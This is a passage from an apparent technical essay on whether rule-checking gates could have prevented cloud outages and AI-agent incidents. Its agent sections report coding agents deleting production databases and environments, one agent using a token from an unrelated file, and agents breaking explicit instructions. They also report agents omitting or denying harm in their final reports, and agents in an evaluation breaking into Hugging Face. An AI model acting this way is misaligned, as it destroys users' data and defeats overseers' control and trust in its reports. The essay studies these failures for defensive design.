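The rule that comes to mind first is even simpler:

```
count(addresses(main_endpoint)) >= 1
```

A gate that applied this rule to the clean-up would have prevented the outage, including its two later phases. But the harmful request was to delete the records of an old plan, much like every routine clean-up before it. To detect the danger, the gate would have needed to look up which plan the endpoint was using and predict what would remain after the deletion. The lookup and the deletion would also have had to be a single transaction. Otherwise, the gate could have done the lookup just before Enactor A wrote plan 110 and allowed the deletion just after, relying on out-of-date information as Enactor A did.

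The rule must also apply to the right records. Howard showed that one of DynamoDB's DNS names supports only IPv4 and correctly returns no address for an IPv6 query, so a rule requiring every name to have every type of address would always fail. The original rule requires only one address, so it would pass a faulty plan that sent a whole region's traffic to one load balancer.

The rule would have helped much less as an alarm. Hundreds of alarms went off within the team responsible, and one pointed directly at the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it.

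A mistaken rejection would have done very little harm here, because some old records would have stayed in place for longer. AWS switched off the automation worldwide during the outage and did not have it running again in every region until 28 October. DynamoDB could run without it because the team adds capacity weeks or months before the service needs it, but few repairs to a failing service can wait that long.

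### A collapse after the repair

Most of the disruption came after engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to manage the physical machines they run on. DWFM holds a lease on each machine and has to confirm it through DynamoDB every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

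At 2:25 a.m., DWFM began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and DWFM then queued more attempts. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It is a metastable failure because it continued after its trigger was gone.

An invented example shows how limiting the number of machines DWFM works on at once would help. Suppose 100,000 machines need leases, DWFM can complete 5,000 a minute, and an attempt times out after five minutes. If DWFM works on all of them at once, each attempt takes 20 minutes, so they all time out. If it works on 20,000 at a time, each group takes four minutes, and the whole fleet has leases after 20 minutes.

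AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected DWFM hosts, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers, and that system did not return to normal until 10:36.

This phase is unstated but only just expressible. A program can check a limit on simultaneous lease attempts, and DWFM could presumably measure its own queue. But the phase is not expressible for a gate that receives only proposed changes, because no proposed change caused the collapse. AWS plans to add tests that exercise DWFM's recovery, while the systems that distribute data within EC2 will get a limit based on queue length.

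The repair itself caused customers to receive "request limit exceeded" errors for hours, so a gate that forbids rejecting requests would have blocked it.

### Health checks that removed working machines

The late network settings caused trouble for AWS's Network Load Balancer service. Its health-check system tests machines regularly and removes any that fail. That morning it was bringing in new virtual servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed the tests, passed, then failed again, so capacity kept disappearing and returning. The extra load slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover and took more capacity out of service. Some customers' remaining machines couldn't carry the traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled the automatic failover, and all the healthy machines returned to service.

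The health-check system enforced a sensible rule, that unhealthy machines should not receive traffic, but its readings were misleading. Nothing enforced a second sensible rule, that enough machines must stay in service. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. With this limit, the automation will keep some machines in service even though they appear broken, because the readings may be wrong.

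The invariant for this phase was also unstated but expressible, and more clearly expressible than the one for the collapse of DWFM. A program could have counted the remaining machines before each removal and refused to proceed.

### Amazon S3, 2017: a mistyped command

AWS had added a similar limit to a different tool eight years earlier. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2017) describes an outage of S3, its file storage service, on 28 February 2017. An authorized engineer investigating slow billing followed an established playbook to remove a few servers. The engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed a larger set, including servers for two other subsystems. One of these tracked the location of every stored object in the region, so S3 could not handle requests without it.

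Both subsystems needed a full restart. AWS had not done one in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart took longer than expected. S3 was back to normal about four hours and 17 minutes after the command.

After the outage, AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. This is the clearest example of an outage where the missing rule could have been written down beforehand. The check is simple and doesn't depend on predicting how an engineer might mistype a command. However, it must account for every subsystem each server supports, because a check on the billing servers alone would have missed the damage.

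AWS also said in 2017 that it was auditing its other operational tools for similar checks. If that counts as a written, company-wide guarantee, the load balancer failures of 2025 violated a guarantee that was stated but not checked. The audit may have missed the automatic failover because it runs without an engineer.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: blank fields

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's incident report in full. The outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a feature for extra quota checks and released the code region by region. But the new code ran only when processing a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet, so the gradual release did not test it.

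On 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes. In the large Iowa region, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

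Two rules could have stopped this outage. One is a gate that rejects policies with blank required fields, which Google does not mention having. The other is Google's practice of putting new features behind a *feature flag*, which turns a feature on gradually, starting with internal projects. Google says a flag would have exposed the problem before customers were affected, and that it will now enforce flags for all changes to critical programs. The word "enforce" suggests that flags were already expected, so the flag rule was probably stated but unchecked. If flags were only a common habit, the rule was unstated but expressible.

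The code would have satisfied a rule requiring gradual release, because Google did release it gradually. The rule might not have covered the policy, which Google treated as data. Google has since promised to release such data gradually too. It also plans to make Service Control fail open, as Gatekeeper does in Kubernetes, since a few customers exceeding their quotas is much better than a global outage.

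### Cloudflare, November 2025: a limit that was enforced

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted automated visitors, or bots. Its servers use a file of *features*, the traits a machine-learning model uses to recognize bots. A database query generates a new version of this file every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November, a change to database permissions gave the query access to a second set of tables. The query didn't specify which set to use, so it filled the file with duplicates.

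The software on the servers reserved memory for features in advance, so it limited them to 200, far above the roughly 60 in use. The new file exceeded that limit. The program checked the limit correctly but had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed. Websites returned errors for about three hours, and Cloudflare took more than two hours after that to restore everything.

In this Cloudflare outage, a limit on the file had been stated, and a program checked it at the right time and got the right answer. The harm came from how the program responded and where the check ran. If Cloudflare had applied the same limit before sending out the file, it could have rejected the new file and continued with the old one.

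Ignoring the error would have caused a different problem. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every visitor to their sites received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people.

Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. In *Code Orange* (2026), the company reported that it had completed the work that would have prevented this outage and another on 5 December.

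### Why an obvious rule may not have been on the list

Hindsight bias, the tendency to consider an event more predictable after it has happened, is a serious problem for all of these placings, because the postmortems describe the one path that led to failure and leave out the many others that engineers might have worried about. DynamoDB alone maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records. Before October 2025, "the clean-up must not delete the plan in use" would have been one of many possible rules, and nothing would have marked it as urgent.

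Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, wrote a small model of the Planner and two Enactors. A model checker is a program that explores every possible order of a system's steps and reports any order that breaks an invariant. Younas first wrote a fairly complicated invariant, that DNS must stay valid if an older plan replaces a newer one. He arrived at a simpler one, that the active plan must never be deleted, only after rereading AWS's summary. The checker found the fault with either invariant, but Younas acknowledges that hindsight helped him.

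*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a second model, which began as a ChatGPT translation of Younas's. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as one uninterrupted step, so the failure could not occur in it. The failure appeared once the modeler split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Finding it therefore required detail in the right part of the model as well as the right invariant, and the modeler knew which part because the outage had already happened.

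AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage. When the team built one afterwards, it found that the original design was correct and that small later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so a check of the design when it was new would have passed. Ordinary tests would probably have passed too, since Howard says a test might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the outage. He describes plan 110's real counterpart as "much older than we ever imagined".

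Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the saved rollback pointer. Each was a sensible defense against a failure that somebody had imagined, but the post concludes that "the ones that we couldn't imagine are the ones that bite us."

The designers still bear some responsibility for missing this fault, because they didn't need to predict an Enactor's unusual delay to ask whether each check would still be true when the program acted on it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* calls the fault a classic one, in which a program checks a condition and acts on it later, and argues that anyone familiar with such systems could foresee how it unfolds.

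Some failures are harder to write a rule against, even afterwards. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365's email and many related services failed. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to a hidden defect in a special configuration of Windows, which made servers unresponsive under heavy load. The defect surfaced when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination is within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect. A rule against it would have blocked ordinary work, so this outage was probably not expressible as a rule unless the gate had data from a load test that revealed the defect.

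### Rules that need no foresight

The best reply to the argument from hindsight is that some rules don't depend on predicting a particular failure. The rule "never empty" would work against a race between programs, a typing error or a malicious agent, just as Google's minimum-capacity rule blocked a bug nobody had foreseen. The table applies three generic rules to the outages above and to a Cloudflare outage of February 2026.

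| Outage | Never leave it empty | Never remove too much capacity | Never change everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS 2025: address record | Prevents it, if the gate predicts what remains | Prevents it, on the same condition | No help, since one record serves the region |
| AWS 2025: leases | No help | No help | Prevents it, if it covers lease attempts |
| AWS 2025: load balancers | No help | Limits it | Limits it |
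| Amazon S3 2017 | No help | Prevents it | Limits it |
| Google Cloud 2025 | Prevents it, if it covers policy fields | No help | Limits it, if it covers data |
| Cloudflare 2025 | No help, since the file was too full | No help | Limits it |
| Cloudflare 2026 | Prevents it, if it covers the request's parameter | Limits it | Limits it |

At least one of the three rules would have helped in every row, which is encouraging. However, these rules are easy to choose after reading about these outages, and the many conditions in the table also require some foresight, such as deciding what must not be empty.

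The Cloudflare outage of February 2026 shows how much depends on that choice. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. A new clean-up task was supposed to request a list of the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the relevant parameter blank, so the server returned every prefix. The task began deleting them, and by the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, it had removed about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the customers' total.

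A rule that the set of announced prefixes must never be empty would have allowed all of these deletions, because three quarters of the prefixes remained. Applying the same rule to the blank parameter would have stopped the task before it deleted anything. A limit on the speed of deletions depends less on having chosen the right value to check, and Cloudflare plans to add a limit that stops changes that are too fast or too broad.

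Limits on speed also have drawbacks. Cloudflare sends out its bot file quickly because attackers keep changing their methods, and AWS sometimes needs to move traffic out of a failing zone at once. Howard discusses giving DynamoDB a slow lane for everyday updates and a fast lane for emergencies. However, a rarely used fast lane may not work when someone needs it. An operations agent would probably need the fast lane often.

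A generic rule also depends on accurate sensor readings. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data center in the UK lost its electricity supply on 20 October 2026. Its controller was supposed to start the generators when no supply was available. A second supply line was disconnected for repairs, but the sensor was on the far side of the open switch and still detected voltage, so the generators never started. The batteries ran out within minutes. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely before then, but the controller blocked the transfer because of the same false reading. The rule was stated and checked, and enforcing it delayed the recovery.

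Some rules are missing even though engineers had seen the need for them before the outage. Cloudflare's faulty clean-up task was itself part of the company's program to make changes safer, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes. Tuber and Trumic say that when the task ran, colleagues were already building staged testing and better correctness checks for the same system but had not finished deploying them.

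## Incidents in which an AI agent made the change

People and conventional programs made the changes that caused all of those outages. AI agents have since caused outages too, but the best-documented ones are much smaller, and at first sight a one-line ban on deletion would have stopped most of them.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, had an outage in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the cause.

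The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

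Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user changes that setting. Amazon also calls the event extremely limited and says no customer asked about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

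On either account, one engineer's session could delete a live environment without a second person checking first, so the dispute matters less for a gate than it might seem. The missing rule was a ban on deleting a production environment without a second approval. A second approval was usual, and Amazon expected the engineer to have narrower permissions, but neither safeguard applied. The outage therefore fits best in the stated but unchecked class. If the safeguards were only unwritten habits and expectations, it was unstated but expressible.

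A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, "small but entirely foreseeable". (Amazon denies that a second one affected AWS.) Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, but AWS normally required a second approval, which suggests that it had recognized the danger beforehand. To foresee the danger, it was enough to know that Kiro could delete the environment without anyone reviewing the decision. The DynamoDB failure of October 2025, in contrast, required an unusual delay to coincide with a clean-up.

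Why Kiro chose deletion is still unclear. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the case offline and ran a current model through it 30 times. The model caused no harm in any run. They caution that a failed replication doesn't disprove an incident report, because most of these reports leave out the conversation and tool output that led to the harmful step.

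### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the production database anyway. Both rules were only instructions to the model, so they were stated but unchecked.

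The command that caused the damage probably looked less destructive than it was. According to the reports, the cause was a database that development work shared with the live site, so Wang and colleagues built a version of the incident in which the harmful command is `make test`. The agent fixes a bug and runs the tests to check its work, but the test setup recreates a table in the production database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of these sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. An agent could easily treat running tests as allowed during a freeze on changes.

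In the second case, the command was `terraform destroy`. Terraform is a tool that builds infrastructure from text files and keeps a *state file* listing what it has built. The command removes everything on that list. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up a new website on 26 February 2026:

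1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed and began building everything again.
2. He stopped it and had the agent start deleting the duplicates one by one.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one listing the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform.
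4. The agent then switched to `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler".

The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. AWS restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. Terraform and AWS both offer protection against deletion, but he had not switched on either, so the invariant could have been expressed but was not stated. The agent had rightly advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

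The third case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes an incident of April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent this request to Railway, the company hosting the database:

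```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The storage volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a version-control tool, so read literally, that rule doesn't cover storage volumes. The instructions also prohibited guessing, which no program could check for. The invariant violated in this incident was stated but unchecked if the git rule is read for its intent, and unstated but expressible if it is read literally.

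Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete a database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and now delays deletions made through the API too.

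The agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, is weak evidence of why it acted. Wang and colleagues found that agents often misreport their actions. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

### What a ban on deletion would have to know

A simple ban exists for each of these cases, but the gate needs more information than the wording of the command:

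| Incident | Simple ban | What the gate would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | No deleting a production environment | Which environments serve customers |
| Replit | No dropping tables in production | Which database the test setup will reach |
| DataTalks.Club | No destroying a production database | Which systems the current state file lists |
| PocketOS | No deleting a production volume | Which volumes hold production data, even when the request goes directly to Railway |

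Developers run tests and delete temporary infrastructure every day, so banning those commands everywhere would block normal work. The harm in these incidents depended on what the commands were run against. Even the deletion of the course platform, which looks simple, resulted from an interaction between two state files. A protection setting on the database itself avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to any command or tool that attempts the deletion.

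Wang and colleagues also compared instructions with checks. In cases selected because the model had usually failed them, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message reduced this to between 67% and 80%. A separate set of tests used checks on the agents' tools, such as lists of permitted actions and restricted credentials, and harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (4%) across five models. In variants written to get around the checks, it rose to 98 of 352 (28%), mostly because a check matched one form of an action and the variant used another. The checks came from the incident reports or the vendors' later fixes, so their designers had the benefit of hindsight.

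### Are most agent incidents plain destructive actions?

The cases above are famous partly because they are simple, so they may not be typical. Wang and colleagues collected 199 verified incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action the agent chose led to harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 72 caused real harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, but it occurred in only 32 of the 72 (44%).

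In 23 of the 72 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target. In another 21, it took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. In seven, it broke an explicit instruction. If rules could have stopped all 51 of these, they could have prevented 71% of the incidents, compared with perhaps a quarter to a half of outages in general. The 71% is a generous estimate because it assumes that the gate can always identify the target. The 72 incidents include data leaks and mistaken payments as well as outages.

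User complaints suggest a more varied picture. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 reports that users of AI coding tools had posted on GitHub. Of these failures, 134 (24%) involved destructive operations. In 100, some of which may also be among the 134, the agent bypassed an access control or a list of forbidden actions. Some of those 100 probably belong to the rare stated and checked class, because a check existed and failed.

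One user told an agent to add new code to a production system without modifying any existing code. The agent broke this rule by editing a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent also added a library that did not work in that environment, which crashed production. A gate enforcing the user's rule would have blocked the edit but allowed the new library.

Plain destruction is common in agent incidents, but it is not the majority in either collection. The large cloud outages of 2025 mostly involved interactions, but the Amazon S3 outage in 2017 began when an engineer removed too many servers. Different defenses could explain much of the contrast between agent incidents and large outages. Large cloud companies have had years to limit simple deletions, and their remaining outages tend to involve interactions. Grigorev had no such limits, and Kiro acted without the usual second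 approval. As companies add simple rules for agents, the remaining agent incidents will probably look more like the large outages.

Reporting also favors simple cases, because a deleted database is easy to trace to the agent that deleted it. In March 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. According to Amazon, only one involved AI. In that case, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A gate on the AI tool would have had no command to check, because the engineer made the change. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them.

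None of these collections can give a failure rate. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, including 92 safety failures without an attacker, and warn that such a catalog does not count the agents that ran without trouble. Evidence about operations agents is also scarce. Only two of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents fall under cloud operations, compared with 67 under coding.

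### Agents as first responders

More evidence will come if companies put agents on call. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that they should. Alert thresholds and on-call rotations exist because human attention is scarce, so teams ignore weak signals to avoid waking an engineer. An agent could read every log, investigate several explanations at once, repair what it can and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. It could also check each proposed change for risks before release. Tane has a stake in this idea because he is building a company on it, but parts of it already work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes using Claude as the first responder when software builds and tests fail, where mistakes do less harm than in a live service. When a colleague reported that about 44 tests weren't running, Claude traced the problem to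 a setting somebody had switched on that morning.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) answers Tane by arguing that an on-call agent is a form of automatic control, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. A controller has to be complex to handle a wide range of problems, and agents are complex enough to handle many of them. But that complexity also makes the whole system harder for people to understand, and the unexpected behavior of complex controllers contributes to the worst failures. Hochstein's examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

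He expects agents to repair many incidents until they meet one they can't handle. They will then try to fix it instead of paging a person, and make it worse. Engineers will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. He thinks better models won't necessarily help, because more capable agents may behave even less like people.

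One of his reasons is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang and colleagues recreated its first step, in which agents with impossible tasks began asking one another for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. In one version, a rule in the prompt forbade messaging other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents that couldn't finish their task still posted on the board.

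Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognize when to stop. Wang and colleagues had an AI judge read 164 sessions that ended in harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting. This counts against Tane, although a sample of harmful sessions can't show how often agents stop in time. But an agent's attempt to recover from an error was the main cause of harm in only two of the 199 incidents, so Hochstein's scenario is still rare in the public record. Tane's design would also prevent some of these failures, because many repairs would be proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects. However, it also allows the automated repairs that worry Hochstein.

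Rules about individual actions may not prevent his scenario, because each attempted repair could be reasonable by itself. A gate could instead count attempts. For example, after two repairs that fail to improve the service's measured health, it could withdraw the agent's permission to make changes and page an engineer. Engineers could write this rule without foreseeing the strange failure, though it would sometimes stop an agent just before the agent found the right repair.

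## Failures of systems whose guarantees were written down

Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze even though a written rule already prohibited it. Mature software without an AI agent fails in a similar way when it breaks a guarantee its developers documented. Researchers have counted how many of the guarantees broken by such software were documented. Others have examined systems whose developers had proved that the code keeps its guarantees.

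### Silent failures in nine systems

Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied silent failures, in which a system breaks a guarantee but keeps running and reports no error. They examined nine widely used distributed systems, including the databases Cassandra and MongoDB and the file system HDFS. From 38,786 tickets in the systems' issue trackers, they drew random samples totaling 1,922 and kept the 747 that seemed to describe production failures. Of these, 268 were silent. The researchers analyzed 109 of the silent failures in depth, preferring tickets with enough detail.

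Silent failures made up 39% of the sampled failures on average, ranging from 20% to 57% depending on the system. Developers had given 45% of the 109 silent failures one of the two highest priorities. In one case, HDFS violated its own placement policy by putting every copy of some data on the same rack of servers, which a rule that only counted copies would not have caught.

The 109 broken guarantees came from these places:

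| Source of the guarantee | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification of a function that other programs call | 53% |
| Documentation of the system's internal behavior | 24% |
| The user's own configuration | 10% |
| Nowhere in writing, but users assumed it | 13% |

Of the failures, 87% broke a written guarantee, and 68% broke one as old as the system's first stable release. In 73% of the cases, the developers had at least one test that covered the guarantee. Those tests missed the failures because developers tend to write a test to confirm that one particular bug is gone. In one HDFS case, copying one line of setup from another test would have exposed the new bug.

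### A record that should have vanished

ZooKeeper, one of the nine systems, stores small shared records that help other programs coordinate. Its developers guarantee that a record of one type, called an *ephemeral node*, exists only as long as the program that created it stays connected. Other programs rely on these records to find out which machines are available. In a production failure that Lou and colleagues describe, the sequence was:

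1. A program that reads messages from Kafka, a messaging system, connected to ZooKeeper and created an ephemeral record of itself.
2. The program crashed, which ended its connection.
3. ZooKeeper should have deleted the record but did not.
4. Other programs looked up the record and kept trying to reach the crashed program.

The guarantee is easy to write as an invariant:

$$\forall r \in \text{Ephemeral}:\ \text{owner}(r) \in \text{LiveSessions}$$

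Every ZooKeeper server keeps its own copy of the list of live sessions, so a program on one server could check this, perhaps allowing a few seconds for the deletion.

The guarantee dates from 2008, and users were still reporting violations ten years later. Lou and colleagues trace four of these violations to four different bugs. In one, ZooKeeper accepted a new record while it was closing the session. In another, it updated its data in the wrong order, so a saved snapshot could miss the deletion. The third was an omission in error handling. The fourth appeared only when a server's clock changed unexpectedly, and it went unnoticed for six years. The invariant covers all four bugs, while a test for any one of them could easily miss the other three.

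### How far the 87% carries over to operations

In this sample, enforcing the guarantees developers had already documented would have addressed far more failures than thinking up new ones. Sampling error could put the 87% anywhere from about 80% to 92%, which doesn't change this conclusion.

However, some written guarantees are hard to turn into rules. A promise to "produce correct results", for example, is too vague. In 14% of the failures, the broken guarantee was a liveness property, and in 26%, a checker would have needed information from several components.

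The failures are also software bugs in issue trackers, not outages or operators' mistakes. A maintenance operation, such as an upgrade or the removal of a machine, helped trigger only 23% of them. Even then, the command may have been reasonable, and a gate that predicts the result from how the software is supposed to work would allow it. The bug makes that prediction, $f(s,a)$ in the proof about gates, wrong.

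A monitor that keeps checking after the command has run would do better. In 40% of the cases, the system kept its guarantee at first and broke it later. In one case, HDFS placed the copies as its rack policy required, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on one rack. Lou and colleagues recommend checking guarantees during and after maintenance.

Another difference is the amount of documentation. ZooKeeper 3.6.2 has 78 client functions, 2,853 public methods, 18 administrator commands and 128 configuration settings, and a single one can have several guarantees. The assistant system that Wu studied had 90 invariants, which is a lot for a hand-written list. With thousands of written guarantees, almost any misbehavior breaks at least one. A company usually writes far fewer rules for its own services, so probably well under 87% of its outages break a written guarantee.

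The selection of tickets may also inflate the figure. The researchers included only resolved tickets marked as bugs, and developers can more easily dismiss a complaint about something they never promised. The sample also leaves out silent failures that nobody noticed. In all 34 cases where users explained how they found the problem, they had noticed something odd elsewhere, such as a strange log entry or an error in another request.

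The finding that does apply here is that a guarantee can fail even when it is old, documented and tested. MongoDB offers some evidence that checking in production helps. Its developers have added many invariant checks to the released program since 2014, and it had the lowest share of silent failures, at 20%. A failed check crashes the program, so some users had crashes after upgrading. MongoDB is only one system, and other differences could explain its low share.

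The checks also have to test the guarantee itself. In 51% of the failures, the faulty function already contained some sanity checks, mostly on its inputs. Lou and colleagues estimate that proper checks of this kind could have detected only 9% of the failures. Their tool, Oathkeeper, instead infers rules about the guarantees from tests written after past failures.

### What a complete proof leaves out

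The most thorough way to close the gap between stated and checked is *formal verification*. Developers write a precise specification, and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it in every case. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes built this way: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and tested it with faults such as duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

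| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the proof checker had crashed |

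More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the protocols that keep copies of the data consistent. The proofs covered these protocols, which are the hardest part to get right, and seem to have worked very well within their limits.

The IronFleet gap is the closest to a missing rule. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a billing service should not then charge the customer twice. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they defined the consistency guarantee differently. People can disagree about whether a formal specification is sufficient even though its requirements are unambiguous.

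Fonseca and colleagues turned this experiment into a method, *negative testing*. A tool disables parts of the code at random and checks whether the result still passes verification. If it does, either the disabled part was unnecessary or the specification is missing a requirement. Operators could test a gate similarly by proposing harmful changes in a test environment and seeing which ones it allows. The search can be slow; for one IronFleet function, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to rediscover the gap.

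The bug in the build tool resembles Gatekeeper's fail-open setting, but it was unintentional. The tool stopped reading the proof checker's output after the first message, so it missed the report of the crash and would have accepted any program, including one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues also sorted a year of reported bugs from four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, only 12 (2%) were in the protocols, while 230 (41%) were in storage on individual machines and 160 (29%) were in management tools. An operations agent works largely through management tools, so a proof that covers only the protocol leaves out much of the software that matters most to the agent. The researchers caution against comparing bug counts between these systems and the verified prototypes, which are much smaller.

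AI has since made proofs far cheaper to produce, but recent work finds problems in the same places. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes.me describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib. One bug came from a missing specification and the other was in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean could make a false proof appear checked. (This does not undermine the genuine proof that Anthropic published.)

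*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents both wrote and verified. The proof checker confirmed 49,280 conditions, yet a mistake in how one program derived its encryption keys violated none of the conditions that applied to it. In another failure, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes machine-made proofs of around 600,000 lines that people hardly need to review, though they must still review the theorem statements, because the proofs establish only what those statements express. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also puts the remaining risk in the specifications. Its reviewers found defects even in published standards, and it concludes that "adequacy cannot be proved".

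### Proofs about Kubernetes

Kubernetes relies on *controllers*, programs that each move part of the running system toward the desired state. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), prove that a controller eventually succeeds. For every description $d$ of a desired state, their property is

$$\Box\big(\Box\,\text{desire}(d) \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box\,\text{match}(d)\big)$$

where $\Box$ means "from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". If the desired state stops changing, the system will at some point match it and then continue to match it. This is a liveness property, so a gate cannot enforce it by blocking actions. A proof about the controller's code can establish it in advance, on the assumption that crashes and other faults eventually stop.

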